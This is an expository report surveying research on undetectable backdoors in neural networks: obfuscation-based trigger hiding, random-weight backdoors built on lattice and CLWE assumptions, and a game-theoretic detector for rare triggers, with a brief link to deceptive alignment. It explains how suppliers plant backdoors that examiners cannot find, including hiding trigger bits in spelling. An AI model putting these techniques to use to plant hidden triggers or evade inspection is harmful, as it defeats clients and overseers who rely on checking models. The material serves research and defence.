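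The paper gives spelling as an example of where to hide the bits: a correctly spelt word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed needs 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelt. So many errors would be easy to notice, and the paper suggests, as a possible defence, correcting typos before the prompt reaches the model. Better steganography could be less conspicuous, but the theorem assumes that it exists.

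This version has no signature, so anyone who sees one triggered prompt and can extract the hidden string can reuse that string. It is not clear which part of a text a signature should cover, and Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicable backdoors in language models to future work. The second model also makes the size condition much harder to meet. If the second model is as large as the first, honest developers have to pad their circuits to about twice their natural size.

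### What obfuscation assumes

Nobody has proved that secure iO exists, and the early candidates fared badly. The first general-purpose one, from 2013, relied on an assumption about multilinear maps that later turned out to be false. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave the first construction from well-studied assumptions. It needed four, and the following year they managed without one of them, learning with errors. The remaining three are:

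- Learning parity with noise over large fields. Given many random linear equations modulo a large prime, a small fraction of which have a random error on the right-hand side, no efficient algorithm can tell the right-hand sides from random numbers.
- The decisional linear assumption, which concerns groups with a bilinear map. Such groups usually come from elliptic curves, and the assumption implies that discrete logarithms in them are hard to compute.
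- The existence of a very simple PRG, in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits although the output is polynomially longer than the seed.

All three must hold against algorithms that run for longer than polynomial time, up to 2^(n^c) steps for some small constant c. In 2024, Seyoon Ragavan, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan replaced the simple generator with a sparse variant of learning parity with noise.

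A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms and so break the second assumption. Constructions based only on lattices might avoid this, but they currently need newer assumptions. Jain and colleagues note several attacks on one of these, evasive learning with errors, but an attack on an assumption does not necessarily break every scheme that uses it.

Obfuscation also cannot replace the other cryptography in the backdoor. If P equalled NP, the perfect minimiser described earlier would be efficient, so iO would exist. But there would be no pseudorandom generators or secure signatures, and an examiner could efficiently search for triggers.

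### How much larger an obfuscated circuit is

The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues assumes only that obfuscating a circuit with M gates takes time polynomial in M and the security parameter. The obfuscated circuit could therefore have M^10 gates, and the proof would still hold.

*Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) cites a construction with a much better bound, which turns a program of length s with n input bits into an obfuscated program of length 2s + poly(n). The factor of two applies to the length of the program's description, not its number of gates. The poly(n) term could easily be larger than any program people might want to run today.

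Jain and colleagues go below a factor of two for pairs of programs that are close, meaning that one can change the first into the second a few bits at a time without changing the function along the way. Any two equivalent programs of length s become close if each has another s bits of room, which is the source of the factor of two. One can then write the second program into the spare room bit by bit, switch over to it, and erase the first.

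A backdoor needs less space. One can write the trigger test for a seedless r into the honest circuit's padding and then connect it, without changing the function at either step. If the trigger test and the rest of the backdoor take a bits to describe, the method gives an obfuscated program of about s + a bits plus a polynomial in the security parameter. However, it relies on a particularly compact form of iO that nobody has yet built from standard assumptions.

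There is also a limit from below. Lu and colleagues prove that unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP, no efficient iO scheme can keep the obfuscation of every circuit of size s below

s + s/(b·log s) + λ^c,

where b is a fixed constant and c can be any constant. They prove this for circuits with many output bits, and the case of a single output bit remains open. For a circuit with a billion gates, s/log s is about 33 million. The constant b could make the true minimum much smaller, so this is only a guide to the scale. It does suggest that the unavoidable cost of hiding a trigger test may exceed the cost of the test itself, which was 182,000 gates for the generator.

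These results concern size, but running time is the more immediate obstacle. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explain in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* that most recent constructions, including that of Jain, Lin and Sahai, produce a compressed store of "garbled" programs, each valid for one input. To evaluate an input, the user unpacks its garbled program and then runs it. They describe the resulting overhead in space and time as prohibitive, and general obfuscation as a purely theoretical tool.

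Canetti and colleagues' own proposal repeatedly makes small random changes to a reversible circuit, one in which every gate can be undone, without changing the circuit's function. For a circuit with m gates on n wires, the obfuscated version has m·poly(n, κ) gates, where κ is the security parameter, so its size grows linearly with m for fixed n and κ. The proposal relies on new assumptions about random reversible circuits, and Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that one of these assumptions might be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false.

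### What people have obfuscated so far

One early implementation could obfuscate nothing more complex than a 16-bit point function, which outputs 1 on a single secret input. In this report's terms, that is a trigger test with 15 AND gates. Hiding it achieved little in practice, since anyone can find the secret by trying all 65,536 inputs. By 2017 implementers were obfuscating small pseudorandom functions, but they used multilinear maps, the tool that had failed in the first candidate.

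Specialised obfuscators for point functions are much more practical than general-purpose ones and rely on ordinary cryptographic assumptions. They can hide a backdoor's password, but a reader can still see that the circuit checks for one, so they do not provide white-box undetectability.

In 2025 researchers demonstrated obfuscation with small overheads on C-17, a standard benchmark circuit with five inputs and six gates. Their method relies on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, which a client who receives only a file of weights does not have. C-17 is also small enough to check exhaustively, since its truth table has only 32 rows.

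A team in the Ethereum Foundation's PSE group is trying to build iO in software from lattices. PSE's public roadmap, *Machina iO*, listed obfuscating programs with inputs of at least 64 bits among its goals for 2026 and was 10% complete in the spring. A cryptography podcast host who interviewed the team wrote in Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* that truly practical iO was still a long way off.

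The circuit for even a small image classifier has thousands of input bits and perhaps a billion gates. No implementation can handle a circuit close to that size, so although the theorem shows that the attack is possible in principle, nobody could currently carry it out on a useful model.

### Would an honest developer obfuscate?

Even a fast obfuscator would help a builder only if honest developers obfuscated their models too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest developers have good reasons to. Anyone who has a model's weights can study its design, reuse parts of it, and sometimes extract private training data. Many companies therefore keep their weights secret and only let customers send queries. If a company could release an obfuscated model instead, customers could run it on their own computers, which would save the company the cost of serving them. Kalavasis and colleagues compare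 this with Microsoft Office, which is distributed as machine code without the source code.

The commercial motive is plausible, but iO may not satisfy it. The benefits the authors describe would follow if an obfuscated model revealed nothing beyond its answers to queries. In the 2001 paper that introduced iO, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. iO guarantees only that the obfuscated circuit reveals no more than any other circuit of the same size that computes the same function. How well this protects a model's weights depends on whether some circuit of that size conceals them. The authors acknowledge that no form of obfuscation protects training data that an attacker can infer from the model's answers.

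Another weakness of the comparison with Microsoft Office is that the theorem does not apply to machine code. Machine code is hard to read, but there is no proof that equivalent programs become indistinguishable when compiled to it. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether heuristic obfuscation of this kind could hide a backdoor in practice.

Some assumption about honest developers is unavoidable. If training is deterministic and the client has the data and the code, the client can repeat the training and compare the result with the delivered model weight by weight, and any difference reveals the tampering. For a backdoor to be undetectable to someone who reads the model, honest models must vary in some way that the builder can exploit. Obfuscation supplies that variation for any training procedure, which is why the theorem is so general.

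The generator alone would be enough if every honest model openly contained the same trigger test, with a random r as its stored value. A backdoored model would store PRG(s*) instead, and no efficient reader could tell the two apart, even without obfuscation. Almost no random r would have a seed, so the test in an honest model would almost certainly never do anything. But honest developers have no reason to include such a test, and a cautious client would delete it. Obfuscation removes both difficulties, because the honest circuit no longer needs a visible test and the client cannot find the one in the backdoored circuit. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether some tool weaker than iO could do the same.

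A client's practical response is to refuse obfuscated models, or at least to treat them as no more transparent than a web service. A supplier who wants to protect trade secrets may not agree to provide an unobfuscated model, and the client then has to rely on checking inputs as they arrive. The theorem does not apply if the client receives the network exactly as it came out of training, but training usually starts from random weights, which the supplier also chooses.

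## Backdoors in random weights that add no gates

A password check adds about a hundred gates to a model, and a signature check adds hundreds of millions. A supplier who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor without adding any gates. Some networks contain random weights that training never changes, and the supplier can draw these from a slightly different distribution. The architecture, training data and training algorithm stay the same. The backdoored network has as many units, weights and layers as an honestly trained one, so it has no overhead in size or depth, and it contains no trigger test that someone inspecting it could find.

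### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. The network has n inputs and one hidden layer of m units. For each hidden unit, the honest algorithm draws a vector g of n independent standard normal numbers (mean 0 and variance 1) and a random phase b between 0 and 1. The unit then outputs

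cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g·x is the sum of the inputs weighted by the entries of g. Training never changes g or b. It only chooses the weights with which the last unit adds up the m cosines, and the sign of that sum is the classification.

To plant a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues choose a secret vector s and draw every g so that g·s is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. Adding s to an input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. For example, a unit with g·x + b = 0.1 outputs cos(36°) = 0.81. If g·s = 3.5, the sum becomes 3.6 and the unit outputs cos(216°) = −0.81. Because every cosine changes sign, their weighted sum does too, whatever weights training has chosen. The classification therefore flips even if the training method was designed to resist small malicious changes to the input. The only exceptions are inputs extremely close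 to the decision boundary, which the theorem excludes by assumption.

Every input x is the triggered version of another input, x − s, so this backdoor has no rare trigger region. The two inputs have opposite classifications, but the client doesn't notice because ordinary data never contain two inputs that differ by exactly s. Anyone who sees such a pair can recover the key by subtracting one input from the other.

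The key can be sparse, changing only k of the n inputs, where k can be any fixed root of n. Its Euclidean length is 2√k. With n = 10,000 and k = 100, the length is 20, so each changed input shifts by about 2. The changes are real-valued, so the method suits measurements better than the yes-or-no fields of a loan application.

### Continuous Learning With Errors

Along the direction of s, the backdoored vectors g lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". In every other direction they look like ordinary normal vectors. The layers are 1/(2√k) apart, so k = 100 gives a spacing of 0.05, or about 20 layers per standard deviation. With layers this close together, the mean and variance along s are almost exactly what they would be without a backdoor. Many backdoor detectors look for directions of unusual variance, so they find nothing.

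The evidence that no other efficient method works comes from Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), a problem that Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. The examiner receives many pairs (y, t), where y is a standard normal vector in k dimensions and t is a number between 0 and 1. There are two possible sources:

- t is the fractional part of γ(y·u) plus a small random error, where u is a secret vector of length 1 and γ is at least 2√k.
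- t is uniformly random and has nothing to do with y.

The CLWE assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which source the pairs come from.

The reduction from CLWE to the backdoor keeps only the pairs in which t is close to 1/2. If the pairs were generated with a secret u, each remaining vector y has an inner product with γu that is close to a half-integer, so γu can serve as the key s. If t is unrelated to y, the remaining vectors are ordinary normal ones. Telling pancakes from normal vectors would therefore solve CLWE. For a sparse key, the builder fills the other n − k coordinates with independent normal numbers, which don't help an examiner detect the backdoor. The proof then relies on CLWE in only k dimensions, which is an easier problem when the key changes fewer inputs.

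The rest of the training is honest, so anyone given a set of vectors from either source can run the usual training on them and obtain a complete network. An examiner who could tell honest networks from backdoored ones, even by using every weight and all the training data, could therefore tell which source the vectors came from. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* implemented the construction with ordinary numerical software, and its statistical tests found no difference between honest and backdoored models.

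An examiner with unlimited time could still detect this backdoor by searching exhaustively for a vector s whose products with all the vectors g are this close to half-integers. The theorem uses more hidden units than inputs, and an honest network of that shape almost certainly has no such vector.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It hides a sparse direction in which the random weights vary more than honestly sampled weights would. Its security depends on a different conjecture, that finding a large planted clique in a random graph is hard on average.

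In both versions the supplier tampers only with the random number generator. A proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would therefore protect the client only if it also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply these numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest.

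### A random first layer that compresses

The 2022 result covers networks with a single hidden layer. The theorem that Bogdanov and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 covers networks of any depth, subject to three conditions:

1. The first layer multiplies the n inputs by an m × n matrix A of independent standard normal numbers, with m much smaller than n. Training leaves A frozen.
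2. The later layers change distances by a bounded factor. If two outputs of the first layer are a distance r apart, the network's outputs are at least αr and at most βr apart. The ratio β/α is called the distortion.
3. The inputs are integers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first condition is fairly natural, because such random matrices reduce the number of dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between data points. The second is more restrictive because it rules out ordinary ReLU units, though it allows "leaky" ones that multiply negative numbers by a constant such as 0.01. It also rules out any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs. A classifier with ten classes usually needs such a layer, so the theorem fits models that output an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input for later use.

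The dishonest trainer first draws a secret vector z whose n entries are each +1 or −1 at random. Each row a of the matrix is then a normal vector subject to the condition that

|a·z| ≤ κ√n,

where κ is a very small number. For an ordinary row, a·z is typically about √n in size, so κ measures how much smaller the trainer has made it. Meeting the condition takes only a slight change to each weight. An ordinary row meets it once nearly all of its component along z is gone, which changes each weight by about 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million inputs.

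Since Az is almost zero, A(x + z) is almost equal to Ax for every input x. The later layers magnify the difference by a factor of at most β, so the network gives x and x + z nearly the same output.

### Why unlimited computation does not help the examiner

An honest matrix also has vectors like z. There are 2^n vectors with entries ±1, and a given one satisfies the condition for all m rows with probability of about (0.8κ)^m. The expected number of suitable vectors is therefore

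2^n · (0.8κ)^m.

This is at least 1 when κ is about 1.25 · 2^(−n/m) or larger. Finding such a vector by exhaustive search would then not show that the matrix has a backdoor, because an honest matrix would be expected to contain one too.

The two distributions still differ because the dishonest procedure picks z first, which makes a matrix with twice as many suitable vectors twice as likely to come up. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the number of suitable vectors varies little between matrices, which lets them bound the total variation distance. The bound is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, when m grows with n.

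The remaining difference is that backdoored weights tend to be slightly smaller. A matrix with smaller entries maps all vectors closer to zero, so it has more suitable vectors and comes up slightly too often among backdoored matrices. The examiner can test for this by adding up the squares of all the weights. The expected total is mn for an honest matrix and about m lower for a backdoored one, because each row has lost its component in one direction. With m = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the total is lower by 100, but it varies by about 14,000 from one honest matrix to another. An examiner using this test will guess correctly whether a model is backdoored about 50.1% of the time.

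Such a small advantage can add up if the same supplier delivers many models. In this example, the combined shift over 20,000 independently backdoored models would equal one standard deviation. An examiner with that many models could begin to suspect the supplier but would still not know any of the keys.

### Backdoor strength

Undetectability alone does not make a backdoor valuable. If outsiders can do the same things without the key, nobody needs to buy it. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define backdoor strength as a ratio of two distances between outputs:

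strength = (smallest distance an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest distance the owner's pairs can have).

The outsider has the full description of the model and may choose any two different inputs. The owner's pairs are x and x + z. A strength above 1 means that the owner can make outputs collide more closely than any outsider can. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · distortion),

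up to constants and small factors.

In a network with n = 10,000 inputs, m = 100, five leaky units in a row on each path and well-behaved weights in the later layers, the term 2^(n/m) is 2^100, or about 10^30. The square-root term is 1,000, and the leaky units can contribute a distortion of 100^5 = 10^10. Dividing by both leaves a strength of about 10^17. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so in practice the owner's two outputs would be equal up to rounding. The exponent n/m is the compression ratio, so stronger compression makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect. Here √(m/n) is 0.1, so the statistical guarantee is still rather weak.

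The second and third conditions limit what an outsider can do. With a lower bound on distances, any two inputs with close outputs must also be close after the first layer, so their difference is an integer vector that A maps almost to zero. Without the bound, an outsider might find two inputs that collide only in a later layer, which would give no evidence about A. Finding a vector that A maps almost to zero has to be hard, but it would be easy if the inputs could be any real numbers, because a matrix with fewer rows than columns maps many real vectors exactly to zero and ordinary linear algebra finds them. After such a vector is rounded to integers, A no longer maps it close to zero.

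Bogdanov and colleagues report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that the 2022 backdoor based on random Fourier features has a strength below 1, meaning that an outsider can efficiently find better malicious inputs than the key provides. A likely reason is the scale of the construction. The cosines for two inputs a distance of 1 apart are practically uncorrelated, so moving an input that far in a random direction may well change its classification, whereas the key in the earlier example has length 20. The proof of undetectability still holds.

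### Collisions instead of chosen outputs

The backdoors in earlier sections give a triggered input whatever output the builder chose, and the 2022 random-weight backdoor reverses the output. The 2026 random-weight backdoor instead makes the network treat two distant inputs, x and x + z, as nearly the same, so x + z gets the same output as x.

This control is more limited, because the owner has to start from an input that already has the desired output and can change it only by multiples of one fixed pattern, z. If a lender refuses an application, for example, it will also refuse the application with z added. With images, adding z once changes every pixel by one step of brightness, which is too little to see. Adding it 100 times can hide the picture in noise, yet the network will still give it the same embedding as the original. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an attacker could use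 such pairs to cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems.

A developer can also use the key z legitimately, to prove that they trained a model. Once the developer reveals z, anyone can check the claim with two queries by comparing the model's outputs for the all-zero input and for z. Because this discloses the key, the proof works only once unless the developer uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier without revealing z.

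Other papers from 2026 extend white-box backdoors to pretrained image classifiers, but under different assumptions and with computational or purely empirical evidence of undetectability.

### Small experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tested their construction on Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their network had a frozen 256 × 784 first layer and leaky units, and was trained with a penalty that kept the distortion of the later layers low. A simple classifier using the network's embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for a purely linear model. Shifting the pictures towards grey, so that adding the key would not push any pixel out of range, reduced the accuracy to about 86.5%. In the example they show, adding a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot moved the embedding much less than replacing the picture with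 one of another ankle boot.

The three conditions are thus compatible with a working model, but the theorem guarantees little for a network of this size. The compression ratio n/m is about 3, so 2^(n/m) is about 8, while √(nm) is nearly 450. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed strength is far below 1. The paper leaves the total variation distance at such sizes to future work.

In another experiment, they planted keys in single matrices A with n = 100 columns and ran several algorithms that search for a vector v with entries −1, 0 or 1 that makes Av short. The weights in the table have variance 1/n, and the last column is calculated from the formula for κ.

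| Rows m | Length of Az for the planted key | Best length found by three search algorithms | Length of Az if κ were 2^(−n/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^-10 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^-10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^-10 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The planted keys did hundreds of millions of times better than the search algorithms. However, they are far too good for the statistical guarantee, which requires κ to be no smaller than about 2^(−n/m). An honest matrix would almost certainly have no vector this good, so an unlimited search would expose the backdoor. With κ near that limit, as in the last column, the owner would have a clear advantage only for m = 10. For m = 30, the search algorithms would do better than the planted key.

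Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that the stronger keys remain computationally undetectable, but they have not proved it. If κ is too small, the LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short lattice vectors, can recover the key. In tests with up to 50 columns and m equal to 0.3n, LLL failed to recover the key as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3).

### The lattice assumptions

A lattice is the set of all sums of integer multiples of some given vectors. In high dimensions, no known efficient algorithm finds even approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. Both random-weight backdoors based on lattices rely on the assumption that no such algorithm exists, but for different purposes.

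The 2022 backdoor is undetectable if CLWE is hard. Bruna and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm for CLWE would yield a fast quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in arbitrary lattices. A later proof reduces Learning With Errors, the standard problem about noisy linear equations on which much lattice cryptography is based, to CLWE without needing a quantum computer.

The strength of the 2026 backdoor comes from its hardness assumption. A random matrix has vectors with κ of about 2^(−n/m), but the best known polynomial-time algorithm finds only vectors with κ of about √(m/n). For n = 10,000 and m = 100, these values are about 10^-30 and 0.1. If m grows as some power of n, it is enough to assume that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the worst-case lattice problems. A matrix with a single row requires the stronger assumption that even certain slower, subexponential algorithms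 fail to solve them.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n) steps. It applies to structured lattices, whose extra algebraic properties make cryptography faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm exploits this structure and offers an advantage only at sizes far beyond those in use.

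The backdoor theorems do not depend on structured lattices. They assume that no fast algorithm works for every lattice, so a fast algorithm for a special family does not contradict the assumption. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers was reassuring about the general case. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems based on either structured or unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured ones. CIRG also mentions separate classical attacks that run in slightly less than exponential time, but these too concern structured lattices.

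If someone found a fast algorithm for all lattices, the 2022 backdoor would probably become detectable. The 2026 backdoor would stay as hard to detect as before, because its total variation bound relies on no unproved assumption. But its owner would lose the advantage over outsiders, because anyone could find close collisions in every network of this type, with or without a planted key.

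## Recognising a trigger when it is used

Christiano and colleagues study whether a client who has both the model and a suspicious input can tell that the input is a trigger. A client with unlimited computing time nearly always can, provided that triggers are rare enough. But under the assumptions behind obfuscation, some backdoors have triggers that no polynomial-time client can recognise.

### The game

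An attacker and a defender play a game using a fixed class of functions from n bits to one bit, such as all functions that circuits of up to a million gates can compute.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a base circuit C from the class and a probability distribution D over inputs.
2. Chance draws an input x* from D. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored circuit C' from the class. C' must disagree with C on x*, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, weighted by D.
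4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives C with a fresh random input from D, or C' with x*.
5. The defender accepts the pair as honest or rejects it as backdoored.

The defender has the full description of the circuit it receives and can run it on any number of random inputs from D, but it cannot compare it with the other circuit. If the attacker could not find a permitted C', the defender wins whenever the coin selects the backdoored pair. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing at random wins half the time, so the definition is meaningful only for confidence above 1/2.

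The number ε limits the size of the trigger region. For example, if D is uniform, a supplier who chooses random values for k bits and then submits an otherwise random input with those values is playing this game with ε = 2^-k. Triggers and honest inputs come from the same distribution, so looking for unusual inputs does not help the defender. The game does not cover the random-weight backdoors, because in those the supplier trains only one network and there is no base circuit for it to agree with.

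### Why the attacker must commit first

Defence would be impossible without this order of moves. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center, where the theory originated, explains why. (Deceptive alignment is when an AI system behaves well in training in order to misbehave later.) An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input on which they disagree. Either function could be the original, so the defender could only guess.

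Drawing the trigger at random does not solve this problem if the attacker can see it before choosing C. In the earlier class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, with D uniform, an attacker who sees x* can choose the C that outputs 1 at x* and the C' that outputs 1 at another random input. This removes an existing backdoor instead of inserting one. With n = 40, C and C' disagree on only two of about a trillion inputs. Whether given C or C', the defender receives a function that outputs 1 at a random input, along with an unrelated random input, so no method can do better than guessing at random.

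Now suppose the attacker chooses C first, and C outputs 1 only on some input a. The input x* is then drawn at random, so it is almost certainly not a, and C outputs 0 on it. The attacker has to use the only function in the class that outputs 1 on x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the circuit outputs 1 on the submitted input. This fails only if the random input is a, which has probability 2^-40.

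Real suppliers choose their own triggers, so the rule restricts the attacker. The restriction is mild if the supplier uses a random password, but serious if the supplier can design the base circuit and the trigger together.

### The threshold

How small ε has to be depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, a chapter of Kearns and Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, gives the example of straight lines that separate points in a plane into 0s and 1s. They shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so d = 3. The functions that output 1 on a single input have d = 1, because none of them labels two inputs with 1.

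Christiano and colleagues prove that, if the defender has unlimited computing time,

- no method wins with probability above max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2), and
- some method wins with probability at least max(1/2, 1 − 15dε).

The two bounds match up to a constant factor. As n grows, the defender's confidence tends to 1 exactly when dε tends to 0, that is, when the altered fraction ε is small compared with 1/d.

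The upper bound comes from the following attack. Take d inputs that the class shatters and set one of them aside. Let D give each of the other d − 1 inputs probability min(ε, 1/(d − 1)) and give the remaining probability to the one set aside. The attacker flips a coin to label each of the d − 1 inputs and takes C to be a function with those labels. If x* is one of these inputs, the attacker switches to the function in which only the label of x* is different.

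Flipping a uniformly random label gives another uniformly random label, so the labels of C' are as random as those of C, and the defender can do no better than guess. The defender is forced to guess with probability (d − 1)ε, and loses half of those games. With d = 1,001 and ε = 0.001, this probability is 1, so the defender loses half of all games.

### Relearning the base circuit by vote

For the lower bound, the defender tries to predict the base circuit's output on the submitted input. If the prediction is correct, it matches the actual output on an honest pair and differs from it on a trigger, so the defender can distinguish the two cases by comparing the outputs.

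The prediction comes from a method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. From m − 1 random labelled examples, it predicts the label of a new random input and errs with probability at most d/m. The method lists every labelling of the m inputs that some function in the class produces, and links two labellings if they differ on a single input. Each link has an arrow, fixed in advance, that points to one of its two labellings. If the examples don't determine the new label, the two possible labellings are linked, and the method predicts the one the arrow points to. One can always arrange the arrows so that at most d lead away from any labelling. A prediction is wrong only if the arrow for the new input leads away from the true labelling, which happens for at most d of the m inputs, and each of the m is equally likely to be the new one.

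The detector of Christiano and colleagues uses this predictor repeatedly:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs from D and run the given circuit on them to obtain labels.
2. Use these examples to predict the output on the submitted input.
3. Repeat with fresh examples until there are r predictions.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the circuit's actual output, and accept otherwise.

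The defender learns too little about the base circuit from a small sample, but a large sample is likely to include an input that the attacker altered. Setting the sample size m just above 1/(5ε) keeps the chance of including one to at most 1/5.

If the pair is honest, each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, so the expected share of wrong predictions is also at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, the probability that more than half are wrong is at most 2d/m. This bound does not require the predictions to be independent, and they are not, since they all concern the same input and some inputs may be hard to predict from any sample.

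If the pair is backdoored, a vote can be wrong because its sample contains an altered input, or because the predictor would have failed even with the base circuit's own labels. For a majority of votes to be wrong, at least one of these problems must affect a quarter or more of the votes. The samples are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that a quarter or more of them contain an altered input is at most e^(−r/200), which approaches zero as the number of votes r grows. The chance that the predictor fails on a quarter or more of the votes is at most 4d/m. Averaged over the coin toss, the total chance of losing is about 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

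The order of moves matters to the proof because the predictor's guarantee is for a random input independent of the choice of function. The attacker commits to C before x* is drawn at random, so the guarantee applies to C at x*.

The voting idea comes from work on data poisoning, where an adversary replaces a fraction η of a learner's n training examples to cause a mistake on one particular input. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) split the training set into about 7ηn blocks, train a separate predictor on each block and take a majority vote. The adversary can spoil at most ηn blocks, or about one in seven. The error rate is of order dη, and they prove that no learner can do better in general, apart from a constant factor. The margin of the vote also certifies a minimum number of examples that the adversary would have had to replace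 to change the answer. A client who holds the circuit can draw a fresh sample for every vote instead of dividing up a finite training set.

Christiano and colleagues show that, instead of relearning the circuit, the defender can pick a random function from the class, with a probability that falls exponentially with the function's distance from the circuit, and compare its output with the circuit's. This works as well as relearning, up to a logarithmic factor. Both methods replace the circuit with a more typical function that behaves similarly, and a rare trigger is unlikely to work on the replacement.

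### A circuit of a million gates

Suppose a base circuit has 1,000 input bits and 999,960 gates, and a trigger prescribes 40 of the input bits. The backdoored circuit then has exactly a million gates, so both circuits compute functions in the class computable by circuits of up to a million gates.

A class needs at least 2^d functions to shatter d inputs, so counting its functions bounds its VC dimension. Savage's method does this by counting circuits. Each gate is an AND or an OR, and each of its two inputs comes from one of about 1,001,000 places, with or without a NOT. That makes about 2^43 possibilities per gate, or 2^(43 million) for a million gates. This count includes every circuit once for each ordering of its gates. Dividing by the number of orderings leaves about 2^(24.4 million) functions, so d is at most 24.4 million.

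| Prescribed bits k | Chance that a million random tests hit the region | Detector's guaranteed chance of winning, with enough votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09% | 66% |
| 35 | 0.003% | 98.9% |
| 40 | 0.00009% | 99.97% |

Each extra bit in the trigger shrinks the set of inputs that activate the backdoor. This makes the trigger harder to find, but it also makes it easier to recognise, because a sample is less likely to contain one of those inputs and the defender can therefore learn from larger samples.

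The detector can work without sampling any inputs from the trigger region. For k = 40, even a single prediction based on 7.3 billion random examples loses at most 0.7% of games. Those examples miss the trigger region entirely with probability 99.3%, so they show what the base circuit does. In general, the best single prediction loses at most about √(2dε), and voting reduces this to the order of dε. Voting requires a couple of thousand samples of 220 billion examples each.

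That many inputs would almost certainly include some triggers, but a client only testing the circuit would not know which outputs were wrong.

The game makes triggers as common as honest inputs, so the detector looks better than it would if triggers were rare. Its false alarm rate on honest inputs could be as high as 0.022%. If one loan application in a million were a trigger, the bank might have to look into about 220 false alarms for each real one, which is still far less work than checking a million applications.

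The figures are similar for neural networks. For a layered network with fixed wiring and s threshold units, each with r inputs, Kearns and Vazirani's chapter bounds the VC dimension by 2(r + 1)s·log₂(es), where e is about 2.718. A network with 10,000 units of 1,000 inputs each has about 10 million weights, and its VC dimension d is at most 295 million. For ε = 2^-40, the detector would win at least 99.6% of the time. ARC notes that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. In practice, networks often learn from far fewer examples than the bounds require, and a detector based on ordinary training would benefit too.

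However, nobody could run the detector in the million-gate example, because the predictor has to work out which labellings are possible for billions of inputs, given up to 2^(24.4 million) functions. The theorem shows that the circuit and the trigger together contain enough information to expose the backdoor, but extracting that information may take far too long.

### Fast learners make fast detectors

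If a fast learning algorithm exists for the class, the defender can use it in place of the slow predictor. Leslie Valiant gave the standard definition of such an algorithm in 1984. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if one algorithm can learn every function in the class from random labelled examples, for every distribution D and any error α and failure probability β below 1/2. With probability at least 1 − β, the algorithm must output a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction α of inputs, weighted by D. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/β, and evaluating the hypothesis must also take polynomial time.

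Membership tests for subcubes form a learnable class. The learner starts with all 2n possible conditions, two for each bit (that it is 0 and that it is 1), and removes every condition that an example labelled 1 violates. It never removes a true condition, and it is likely to remove any false condition that examples labelled 1 often violate.

A low VC dimension does not guarantee a fast learner. Kearns and Vazirani show that roughly d/α examples, up to a logarithmic factor and a term depending on β, are enough for any algorithm that outputs a function from the class that fits all the examples. But finding such a function may require trying exponentially many candidates.

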